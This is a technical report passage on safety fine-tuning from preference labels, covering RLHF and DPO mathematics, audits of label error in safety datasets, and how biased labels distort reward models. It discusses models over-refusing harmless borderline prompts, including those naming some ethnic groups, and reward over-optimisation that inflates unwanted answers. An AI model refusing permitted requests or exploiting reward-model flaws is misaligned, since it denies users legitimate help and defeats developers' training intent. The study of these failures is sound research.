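# Safety fine-tuning of language models from preference data, and how flawed labels make it fail

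## What safety fine-tuning is and how preference labels steer it

Safety fine-tuning is a late stage of training in which developers teach a language model which requests to answer and which to decline. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous amount of text, which makes it good at continuing documents but not much else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more questions, about Germany and then Italy. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of data until the model answers requests, or refuses those that developers want it to decline.

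Telling those requests apart takes more than spotting dangerous words. Someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a running program, but the question is worded much like one about how to kill a person. A harmless request that resembles a harmful one in wording or topic is called a *borderline prompt*. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a test suite of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones, which were made by editing the harmless questions as lightly as possible. Models have publicly refused borderline prompts. Lambert reproduces a reply in which an early chat model, asked how to kill a Linux process, declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Such replies have become rarer since 2023.

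### What the labeller sees

Much of safety fine-tuning relies on comparisons between replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, collected them. Paid workers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose between two possible replies. They picked the more helpful and honest reply in ordinary conversations, and the more harmful one in red-teaming, where people deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model. Workers could also mark how strong their preference was, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and stored the rest as simple either-or choices. The first batch contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from red-teaming.

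For the Python question, the worker might see one reply that gives the command to stop the process and another that apologises and declines. The worker clicks the reply with the command. For the murder question, a red-teamer clicks the reply that contains instructions because it is more harmful, and the other reply is marked as better in the training data. Each comparison produces a *preference pair*, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Training on the pair adjusts the model's parameters to make the chosen answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, for that prompt and similar ones.

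The pair records neither the reason for the choice nor any judgment of the request. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative, and both may be bad. If both replies to the murder question give instructions, the vaguer set becomes "chosen". *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) has the same limitation. It had workers mark the more harmful of two replies and used those marks to train a model that gives more harmful replies lower scores. These scores rank replies without showing which ones are acceptable.

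Either a person or another language model, called the *judge*, can choose the better answer. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for one common training method now come from judges. Developers can also compute a reward from a written set of rules. The *supervising signal* is whatever the training process uses to determine which answer is better.

### Imitating example answers

The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, and has three steps. Leading developers now run many more rounds and add other kinds of training, but they still build on these steps.

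Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Developers collect prompts together with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. Write x for the prompt, y for the example answer, and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives y in reply to x. Training lowers this quantity, the loss:

loss = −log π(y | x)

Logarithms here are natural. The loss is a sum over the answer's tokens, and the less probable the model made a token, the more that token adds to the loss. Developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers, not users' questions. The distribution π is called the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. This report uses *governing policy* for policy in the sense of written rules.

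To teach refusal by imitation, developers pair the murder question with a well-written refusal and the Python question with the command. This works up to a point, but the model only gets answers to copy. A comparison adds an answer to avoid.

### From pairs to a reward

The second step turns comparisons into scores. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, which assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that labellers choose between answers with some randomness. The probability that answer A beats answer B is

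P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is 2 higher than the other's wins about 88% of the time.

Nobody can observe the hidden reward, so developers fit a *reward model* to estimate it. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. With A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one, training lowers the average over all pairs of

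loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where r now stands for the reward model's own score. A pair with equal scores costs 0.69. The cost falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2, so the strongest corrections come from pairs that the reward model currently ranks the wrong way round. The arithmetic has an unpleasant side. Swap the label on a pair that the reward model had right, and that pair now produces one of the strong corrections.

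The formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the rewards of all the answers to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. So if a refusal scores 3 on the murder question and 1 on the Python question, we can't tell from those scores which request is dangerous. The model has to learn that from whether refusals or helpful answers are preferred for each kind of prompt, so the data must include pairs for both dangerous and harmless prompts.

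### Training the policy on the reward

In the third step the policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process wanders into strange text where the reward model's scores mean little. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Training maximises the average, over prompts x and answers y that the policy itself writes, of

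r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π₀ is the starting model, normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, and it stays frozen. The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has drifted from π₀ and is zero when the two models behave identically. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this drift.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work:

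π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The best policy is the starting model reweighted towards answers with high reward.

A toy case shows how much β matters. Suppose the murder question has only two possible replies, helping and refusing. The starting model helps 90% of the time, and the reward for refusing is 2 higher than the reward for helping. With the same labels and reward model, the best policy refuses 45% of the time when β is 1 and 86% of the time when β is 0.5.

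*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, gets to the same place without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is awkward to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

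loss = −log σ( β log( π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ) − β log( π(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ) )

Each update pushes the probability of the chosen answer A up and that of the rejected answer B down. The push is at half strength at the start, when π and π₀ are the same, and weakens as the policy learns to separate the pair correctly. Training needs no fresh answers from the policy, so DPO is much simpler to run and takes much less compute. Lambert judges that reinforcement learning still gives slightly better results, and that the choice of data often matters more than the choice of method.

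This loss rewards a wider gap between A and B, and the gap can widen while both answers lose probability, as long as B loses more. According to Lambert, this is what typically happens. The lost probability moves to other answers, possibly ones that no labeller saw, though it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

### Over-refusal and under-refusal

A model can fail in two directions. *Over-refusal* is declining a request that the model should answer under the governing policy. *Under-refusal* is giving help that it should withhold under that policy. They correspond to the false positives and false negatives of a medical test. Take 1,000 invented requests, of which the governing policy permits 800:

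| | Policy permits an answer | Policy requires refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Model helps | 720 | 20 (under-refusals) |
| Model refuses | 80 (over-refusals) | 180 |

The over-refusal rate is 80 out of 800 harmless requests, or 10%, and the under-refusal rate is 20 out of 200 harmful ones, also 10%. The overall share of refusals, 26%, is a poor measure of safety, because a model that refused 26% of requests at random would, on average, turn away 208 harmless ones and help with 148 harmful ones. Both rates are needed, because a model can avoid all under-refusals by refusing everything, or all over-refusals by answering everything.

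Sorting replies into the two rows takes some judgement. Röttger and colleagues count a reply that only suggests an alternative as a full refusal, and they classify replies that decline but then answer anyway separately, as partial refusals. They count any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate, so the top left cell can contain a good deal of bad advice.

Reasonable people can disagree about which column a request belongs in, because that depends on the governing policy. Suppose that 30 of the 80 over-refusals were requests for the personal details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues class these as safe, but they acknowledge that a company might accept refusing them to be very strict about privacy. If a company writes that into its policy, the 30 requests move to the right-hand column. Without any change to the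 model, over-refusal drops to 50 out of 770, or 6.5%, and under-refusal to 20 out of 230, or 8.7%.

Many requests keep the same label when the safety policy changes. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a framework for applying different written safety policies to the same content, predicts that few XSTest labels would change under the moderation policies of OpenAI or the industry consortium MLCommons, assuming the grader judges requests by their intent and allows harmless technical content. Asking how to kill a Python process is safe under any sensible policy. Problems arise mostly in narrow areas, such as requests for information about a person that is on the border between public and private.

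Without a written policy, it is hard to say which labels are wrong. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers largely let their workers decide by intuition what "harmful" meant. When two workers disagreed about a reply, one might have made a mistake, or they might have been applying different policies, and the stored pair looks the same in both cases. According to Lambert, companies that buy preference data today usually agree with the supplier on detailed instructions that cover even edge cases. These instructions define what counts as an error for the company, but a user may still consider a refusal excessive when the instructions required it.

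### Four flaws in a supervising signal

*Random flips* swap the chosen and rejected answers by chance, regardless of what the prompt or the answers contain. For example, a tired worker might click the wrong button on the Python question, so that the apology is recorded as the better reply. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume that each pair is swapped independently with the same probability ε, below one half, and derive a loss that corrects for the swaps. The share of swapped pairs is the *flip rate*.

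*Systematic label errors* depend on the prompt or the answer, so collecting more labels does not cancel them out. For example, a group of workers might prefer the refusal whenever the word "kill" appears, whether it refers to killing a person or stopping a program.

*Missing comparisons* leave the model without the evidence it needs to draw a distinction, even when every label is correct. If all the prompts containing "kill" are about people, and the labels correctly favor refusal each time, no pair shows that the model should answer the Python question.

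*Pairs that differ in the wrong respect* are labelled correctly, but their answers differ in something other than the behaviour developers want to teach. For example, if a long, courteous refusal of the murder question is paired with a curt one, the label favours courtesy or length. Because both answers refuse, the pair doesn't compare refusing with helping.

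## How reliable safety labels are

Most safety datasets record a person's judgment that a conversation is unsafe, or that one of two replies is less harmful, but not whether that judgment was correct. To find errors, an auditor can relabel a sample by hand or look for labels that are inconsistent with the rest of the data. Audits of one widely used dataset have produced estimates of the share of bad labels ranging from 5% to almost half, mostly because the auditors defined "bad" differently.

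### Finding errors without an answer key

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, looked for conflicting labels in 11 datasets built from five public collections: online comments with seven kinds of toxicity label, two sets of conversations from Peking University (BeaverTails and SafeRLHF), and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and red-teaming conversations. Their algorithm flagged 6.16% of labels on average, ranging from 2.2% for obscenity in comments to 15.1% for the harmlessness comparisons.

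The algorithm converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and then compares each label with those of the text's nearest neighbours. A conversation marked "safe" among neighbours marked "unsafe" gets a low score. To decide how many low-scoring conversations to flag, the algorithm estimates the error rate from how often neighbouring labels agree. Suppose three similar conversations have the same true label, and labellers make independent mistakes 10% of the time. All three labels will match in 73% of such trios (0.9³ + 0.1³). If labellers make mistakes 20% of the time, all three will match in only 52%, so an observed match rate of 52% suggests an error rate of 20%.

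Checking a label against those of similar prompts only works if the prompts really do have the same true label, and it misses errors they share. If workers marked every question containing "kill" as unsafe, a question about killing a Python process would sit among others with the same mistake, and its label would look correct. A correct "safe" label on a borderline prompt can also look suspicious when the surrounding prompts are real threats. The method is therefore better at catching random flips than systematic errors.

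People checked only some of the flags, so 6.16% is an estimate. It may well be too low, because in BeaverTails the algorithm flagged only 7% of labels, yet estimated that labellers had called 15% of the safe conversations unsafe and 11% of the unsafe ones safe.

The way Zhu and colleagues assigned labels helps explain the two highest figures. Anthropic's workers had only said which of two conversations was less harmful. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled one conversation harmless and the other harmful, which guaranteed a wrong label whenever both were harmful. When they kept the pairs whole and checked only whether the ranking was right, the share flagged as wrong fell from 15.1% to 5.4%. In the red-teaming data, where they flagged 12.4%, they had given each exchange the label of the whole conversation. One flagged exchange, in which the assistant asks what the user needs help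 with, had apparently been labelled harmful because of what came later.

Of these figures, the 5.4% comes closest to measuring a flip rate for preference pairs. It is still a rough estimate, because ranking two harmful replies, or two safe ones, is often a matter of taste.

### What the "harmless" answers contain

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read the answers themselves. They took a random 10% of the roughly 42,000 conversations that Anthropic's workers had preferred as less harmful and sorted them by hand:

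- In 11.8%, the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
- In 44.5%, the assistant was harmless only because it failed. It produced nonsense, repeated the question or did not understand it.
- In 43.7%, the answer was harmful and had won because the alternative was worse.

This is consistent with the 5.4% figure, since the preferred answer in a correctly ranked pair can still be harmful. Most of the problems in this dataset come from the answers that workers had to choose between.

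The researchers labelled each conversation only once. Their categories also have no obvious place for a good answer to an innocent question, although some of the red-teaming prompts were innocent. For example, one worker asked what the assistant would write with alphabet soup. The share of acceptable answers may therefore be higher than 12%, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

"Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the dataset's harmlessness part, which is full of slurs and crime, while "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpfulness part. Chehbouni and colleagues suspected that a model might learn to treat some of these words as signs of danger. They used DPO to train three versions each of three small, older models that had little previous safety training: one version on only the helpfulness part, one on the full dataset, and one on the dataset minus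 every prompt containing any of 50 identity terms. The table gives the shares of XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts that each version refused.

| Model | Helpfulness part only | Full dataset | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

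The researchers then took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and swapped in each of the 50 identity terms. Trained on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but 30% of those that used "young" and 20% of those that used "older". Removing the identity terms from training lowered the refusal rate for almost every group.

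That supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it. The models trained on the reduced dataset also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so part of the drop may come from refusing less in general. The refusal count is also rough, because it relies on phrases such as "I'm sorry", which models also use when they say they don't understand. A dataset in which 44% of the preferred answers are failures would teach models to respond that way.

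### Slips, unclear instructions and different values

Two people may label the same reply differently because one of them misclicked or misread the task, because the instructions don't cover the case, or because they understood the instructions but disagree about what is harmful. A developer would respond to mistakes by training labellers better, and to missing guidance by making the instructions clearer. When labellers disagree about what is harmful, someone has to decide whose view should count.

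Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to distinguish these three causes using only the labels. Their data came from DICES, a public dataset of 350 conversations between a chatbot and a user who was trying to provoke it. For every conversation, the same 123 people rated whether the chatbot's reply was safe, and safety experts supplied reference labels.

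The method first uses a language model to note which features each conversation contains, such as a user asking for advice or a chatbot changing the subject. It then fits a short set of rules to each rater's labels, of the form "unsafe if A and B are present, or if C is". Rules that appear for a rater but not for the experts show where the two disagree. To test the method, the researchers told one AI labeller to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules revealed the difference.

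Some raters in DICES mistakenly marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot's reply was fine. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered these replies safe, but the instructions were unclear about such cases. Ratings also differed between groups. For example, when a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot answered warmly and moved on to Mount Everest, Millennials were more likely than older raters to call the reply unsafe.

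The rules describe what raters did, but we can only guess why. A rater who flags conversations with abusive users may have misread the task or think a polite reply to abuse is itself harmful. Oesterling and colleagues accept that unclear instructions and different values are hard to separate, because clarifying a vague policy usually means favoring one set of values over another.

In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), harm ratings varied more with the features of the prompts than with the traits of the raters. The study had 100 people in the United States rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately chose many prompts from the disputed middle of the range. Features of the prompts, such as a threat to a child, explained 27% of the variation in the ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the analysis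 included combinations of traits.

GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings of 50 prompts with an average error of about 20 points when given that person's ratings of 100 other prompts, and 25 points when given the group's average ratings instead. So at least some of the disagreement between raters is stable and personal. This doesn't necessarily mean they have different values, since some people just use higher numbers than others.

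### Experts disagree as well

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. After a joint 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight scales, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and how clearly the response explained the limits of a chatbot.

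The researchers used two measures of agreement. One was the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. The rest comes from differences between raters and from error. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.40 are poor. The values for the eight scales ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised them to between 0.223 and 0.556.

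The other measure, *Krippendorff's alpha*, compares how much raters differ on the same response with how much scores would differ if someone shuffled them all together:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when raters disagree more than chance predicts. Suppose one psychiatrist gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2. Their scores differ by two points on every response, but two scores drawn at random from the whole pool differ only half the time. Observed disagreement is then twice what chance would produce, so alpha is about −1.

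Psychiatrists applied different standards on the scale for a chatbot's limits, where alpha was −0.203. One gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while another gave 3s, 4s and 5s. In interviews, the stricter one said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

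Jafari and colleagues treat this disagreement as a clash between legitimate clinical philosophies that better measurement cannot resolve. That seems too strong for this example, because an explicit rule about the reminder might remove much of the gap. Someone would still have to choose the rule, and one of the psychiatrists would be applying a standard they did not share.

These statistics probably exaggerate the problem for preference pairs. Both count a difference in strictness as disagreement, but a pair records only which response is better, so a strict and a lenient psychiatrist who rank two responses the same way produce the same pair. But the three psychiatrists differed in more than strictness. One psychiatrist's scores for empathy and for the chatbot's limits were strongly correlated (0.90), while another's were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

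Disagreement was also greater where mistakes would be most serious. Scores differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for responses about ADHD.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

If a person's rating changes when they see the same reply again, it may not reflect a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such inconsistencies in PluriHarms and in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots. One PRISM rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one person gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm rating of 100 and a reworded version a rating of 0.

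PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often make up a judgement on the spot, or give an answer when they have no opinion, as survey researchers have found for decades.

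Inconsistent raters' answers were partly systematic rather than pure noise, so they did not cancel out over many raters. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts.

That figure would probably be lower in an ordinary dataset, because PluriHarms contains an unusual number of disputed prompts, where a few votes can change the result. The link between consistency and high ratings may also come partly from how inconsistency is measured. Ghafouri and colleagues count a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent, so someone who rates everything above 85 can never count as inconsistent. The experiment also doesn't show that the new majority is better than the old one, and the researchers say it is an open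 question whether removing these raters would improve a reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking raters' consistency by showing each rater some items twice, far enough apart that they won't remember their first answer. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds only $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. This check would catch raters who answer at random, but not raters who misread the instructions the same way every time.

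Many existing datasets can't be used to check whether raters label the same reply consistently. In the most widely used preference datasets, raters rarely see the same reply twice, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that these datasets also don't reliably record who gave which label.

### The dispute over majority votes

The usual way to deal with disagreement is to collect several labels and go with the majority. This works well if each label is a noisy reading of the same stable preference. If five raters each label a reply correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another, the majority will be right 94% of the time, and more raters will raise that further.

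By the same arithmetic, a majority vote can be less reliable than a single rater. If unclear instructions leave each rater with only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that further. And if 60% of people consider a reply harmful while 40% don't, there may be no single correct answer. The majority label will be "harmful", the same as if everyone agreed.

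There is a reasonable case for settling labels by vote. Many comparisons are between a clearly better and a clearly worse reply, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that averaging is fine for those. A model also has to respond to every request somehow, so somebody has to turn divided opinions into one behaviour. A statistical model can estimate how reliable each rater is and weight their votes accordingly. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that this still treats all disagreement with the consensus as the same kind of noise, whether the rater had no opinion or a considered one that depends on context.

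Some evidence supports critics who say that votes hide real divisions among raters. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, 2026) searched more than 1,000 publications and found only eight safety datasets that recorded both where raters came from and demographic details such as age. They used an international survey of values to sort the raters' countries into four groups, then looked for items that most people in one group would probably consider unsafe and most people in the other groups would consider safe. Such items made up roughly 10% of most of the datasets that allowed the comparison, and 13.1% of a larger version of DICES, which has 990 conversations and raters from the United States and India.

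The 10% figure depends heavily on the threshold. "Probably" here means a probability above 50%, and raising the threshold to 70% cuts the share to about 3%. As few as three raters could represent a whole group. Culture helped predict ratings in six of the eight datasets after the researchers accounted for demographics, but it explained only about 5% of the remaining differences between raters. Most of the variation is between individuals, as in PluriHarms, and recruiting raters from more countries would not capture it.

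This research also counts only some of the views that voting erases. Saakyan and colleagues look for items that one group alone considers unsafe, but not for items that one group alone considers safe. Oesterling and colleagues similarly suggest adding minority groups' rules to the majority's, but these rules can only make a reply count as more unsafe. A model trained to avoid everything that any group objects to would refuse a great deal. Such refusals can also harm groups, as the refusal rates for prompts about African Americans show.

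I think whether to combine annotators' labels by voting is best decided case by case. Voting works well for correcting independent mistakes, poorly when annotators share a misunderstanding, and not at all when their values conflict.

### Labelling helpfulness and harmlessness separately

People sometimes disagree about which of two replies is better because the question covers both helpfulness and safety. One person may choose the more useful reply and another the more cautious one. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset that labels the two qualities separately. Suppose a user asks for the most effective poisons, and one reply answers while the other declines. The first is labeled more helpful and the second safer. A separate set of comparisons records one overall choice, which in this case is the refusal.

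The dataset also has a safety label for each of its 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, covering 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. These labels address a weakness of Anthropic's comparisons by letting a developer see when both replies are harmful and leave out that comparison. Separate labels don't determine how much helpfulness to give up for safety, so the developer makes that choice instead of the individual labeller.

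Ji and colleagues report better consistency than in BeaverTails, but they credit it to having people and AI label the data together. The comparison therefore can't show how much the simpler, separate questions contributed. Consistency from an AI labeller is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake every time. People still disagreed about which category of harm a reply belonged to.

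### What has replaced the older datasets

Anthropic's comparisons date from 2022, when models often failed to understand questions, which explains many of the useless "harmless" answers. PKU-SafeRLHF contains replies from models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3, and has about a third less garbled text than BeaverTails. PluriHarms is newer still, but with only 150 prompts it is suited to studying disagreement rather than to training.

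No single public dataset has become the standard. The shift to AI judges and detailed labelling instructions should reduce random mistakes and some of the confusion about what "harmful" means, though AI judges also disagree with one another. Leading developers rarely publish their preference data, so the error rates of the labels used to train current models are largely unknown, and the error rates of older datasets are a poor guide to them.

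## What label errors do to reward models and trained policies

The damage from wrong labels depends more on which prompts they affect than on how many there are. A model can usually still learn which answers are better when workers mislabel 20% of pairs at random. But if they mislabel only 2% of pairs and all of those involve the same kind of prompt, the model may learn the opposite of what the developer wanted for those prompts.

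### Random flips shrink the gap between answers

Suppose a careful labeller would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and each label then flips at random with probability ε. The recorded label favours A if the labeller preferred A and the label did not flip, or if the labeller preferred B and it did. The observed preference for A is therefore

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Suppose answer A is preferred to answer B with probability p = 0.9, and each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.2. A then wins a recorded comparison with probability q = 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two answers is the log-odds of the preference, so the flips reduce it from log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05. Even with unlimited data, a reward model trained on these labels would learn a gap less than half the true size.

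But A would still be ahead. Rearranging the formula gives q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so q stays on the same side of one half as p for any flip rate ε below one half. When the flip rate is exactly one half, q is one half for every pair.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, the best policy under that model has a higher average true reward than the starting model, no matter how wrong the gaps between the reward model's scores are. This is because the policy shifts probability from worse answers to better ones.

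The size of the reward gap still determines how far the policy moves. In the earlier toy case, refusing the murder question earned a reward 2 higher than helping, and with β at 1 the best policy refused 45% of the time. Flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the gap to 0.99 and lowers the best policy's refusal rate to 23%. Halving β raises that rate to 44%.

Flipped labels shrink the reward gap most for clear-cut pairs. If 20% of labels are flipped, no observed preference can exceed 80%, which caps the learned gap at 1.39. A true gap of 2 becomes 0.99, while a true gap of 5 becomes only 1.36. A reward model trained on these labels would therefore give a mildly bad answer and a dangerous one much closer rewards than it should.

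### How much random noise a model tolerates

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how corrupted labels affect DPO training on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in conversation. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and used them to label pairs of answers from a smaller language model. They then corrupted a chosen share of the labels and trained the smaller model on the result with DPO. Finally, they used the same reward model to judge how often the trained model's answers were better than those of its starting version.

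Each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when flip rates were below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when they were above 40%. This fits the formula, in which the factor 1 − 2ε is still 0.4 at 30% flips but only 0.1 at 45%. The trained model still beat its starting version more than half the time at 45% flips, but training made it worse at 50%.

Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of noise: purely random flips, flips that were more likely when two answers were close in quality, and flips caused by random errors in the scores. At the same flip rate, all three did similar harm. None of them targeted a particular topic or type of answer, so the kind of error could still matter in other cases.

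Discarding pairs without a clear winner helped with the second and third kinds of noise, even when it removed more than half the data. It didn't help with purely random flips, which are just as common among clear-cut pairs. The researchers decided which pairs were clear using the true scores, which developers don't have. Increasing the penalty on the policy for drifting from its starting point generally didn't help and sometimes made the results worse.

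### Errors concentrated on one kind of prompt

Now take borderline prompts, such as the question about killing a Python process. Suppose that complying is truly better in 90% of the comparisons on such prompts. Workers who dislike the word "kill" flip half of the labels that should favour compliance and 5% of the labels that should favour refusal. The share of recorded labels that favour compliance is

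0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.455

The log-odds drop from 2.20 to −0.18, and the order reverses. A reward model that fits these labels gives refusals slightly higher scores.

If borderline prompts make up 5% of the data and every other label is correct, the overall flip rate is only about 2.3%. The same number of errors spread evenly over the whole dataset would lower the log-odds on borderline prompts from 2.20 to 2.01, which hardly matters. An overall flip rate is therefore a poor guide to safety unless the auditor also checks where the errors are.

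Only a strong bias reverses the order in this example. If the workers flipped 40% of the labels that should favour compliance instead of 50%, compliance would still lead narrowly, at 0.545. A real reward model also learns from related prompts. Many correctly labelled questions about computers might correct its ranking on the Python question, while many threats containing "kill" might make the error worse.

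Label errors can be lopsided. For instance, workers may make more mistakes when the better answer appears second. Nishimori and colleagues show that errors of this type affect a reward model in the same way as random flips at the average rate, because the model scores each answer without regard to its position. Their own example is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to an older model's. This example seems to fit less well, because a reward model could learn to recognise GPT-4's style and overrate it.

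### How optimisation magnifies small errors

Training can turn a reward gap of 0.18 in the wrong direction into a large change in behaviour. If the starting model complies with the Python question 90% of the time and refusing earns 0.18 more than complying, the best policy refuses 12% of the time with β at 1, 40% with β at 0.1, and almost always with β at 0.01. Researchers used both of the lower values in experiments described below. Real training usually stops before it reaches the best policy, so the actual effect would be smaller.

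Optimisation can also make rare mistakes common. Suppose a reward model scores lectures about the dangers of a topic too highly, and the starting model gives such a lecture 1% of the time. Testing the reward model on random pairs of answers would barely reveal the problem, because only about 2% of pairs contain a lecture. But suppose best-of-n sampling is then used to generate 64 answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score. About 47% of these batches (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) contain at least one lecture, which is chosen if the reward model scores it above the other answers.

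Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. If all answers are equally good but the reward model scores lectures 0.5 too high, then with β at 0.1, the share of lectures rises from 1% to 60% under the best policy.

*Reward over-optimisation* occurs when further training against a reward model keeps raising its scores but makes the language model's answers worse. OpenAI researchers measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, but those from the large model rose and then fell. Making the smaller reward models larger or training them on more preference data delayed the decline.

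DPO, which doesn't train a separate reward model, has the same problem. Rafailov and other researchers reported in 2024 that it shows a similar rise and fall as the policy drifts further from its starting point. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that using several reward models and taking the lowest score can help. But if all the models learned from the same workers' biased labels, they are likely to share the bias.

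### Correcting for a known flip rate

If a developer knows the flip rate, a change to the training loss can cancel the effect of random flips on average. Write L(A, B) for the ordinary DPO loss when the label says that A is better, and L(B, A) for the loss when the label says that B is. Robust DPO, or rDPO, the method that Chowdhury and colleagues derived, uses

loss = [ (1 − ε) L(A, B) − ε L(B, A) ] / (1 − 2ε)

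When the policy already favors the better answer in a pair by a margin of 2, the ordinary loss is 0.13 if the label is right and 2.13 if it is wrong. With ε at 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.54 for a right label and 2.79 for a wrong one. Since 80% of labels are right, the corrected loss averages 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels.

The correction adds ε / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, to the strength of the push on every pair. It doesn't identify which labels are wrong, so it strengthens the push on flipped pairs too and relies on correct labels being in the majority. At a flip rate of 20%, it adds 0.33 to a push that starts at 0.5. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that, for a simplified class of policies, the method also needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to guarantee the same performance as with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip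 rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

*Label smoothing*, also known as conservative DPO, has a confusingly similar formula:

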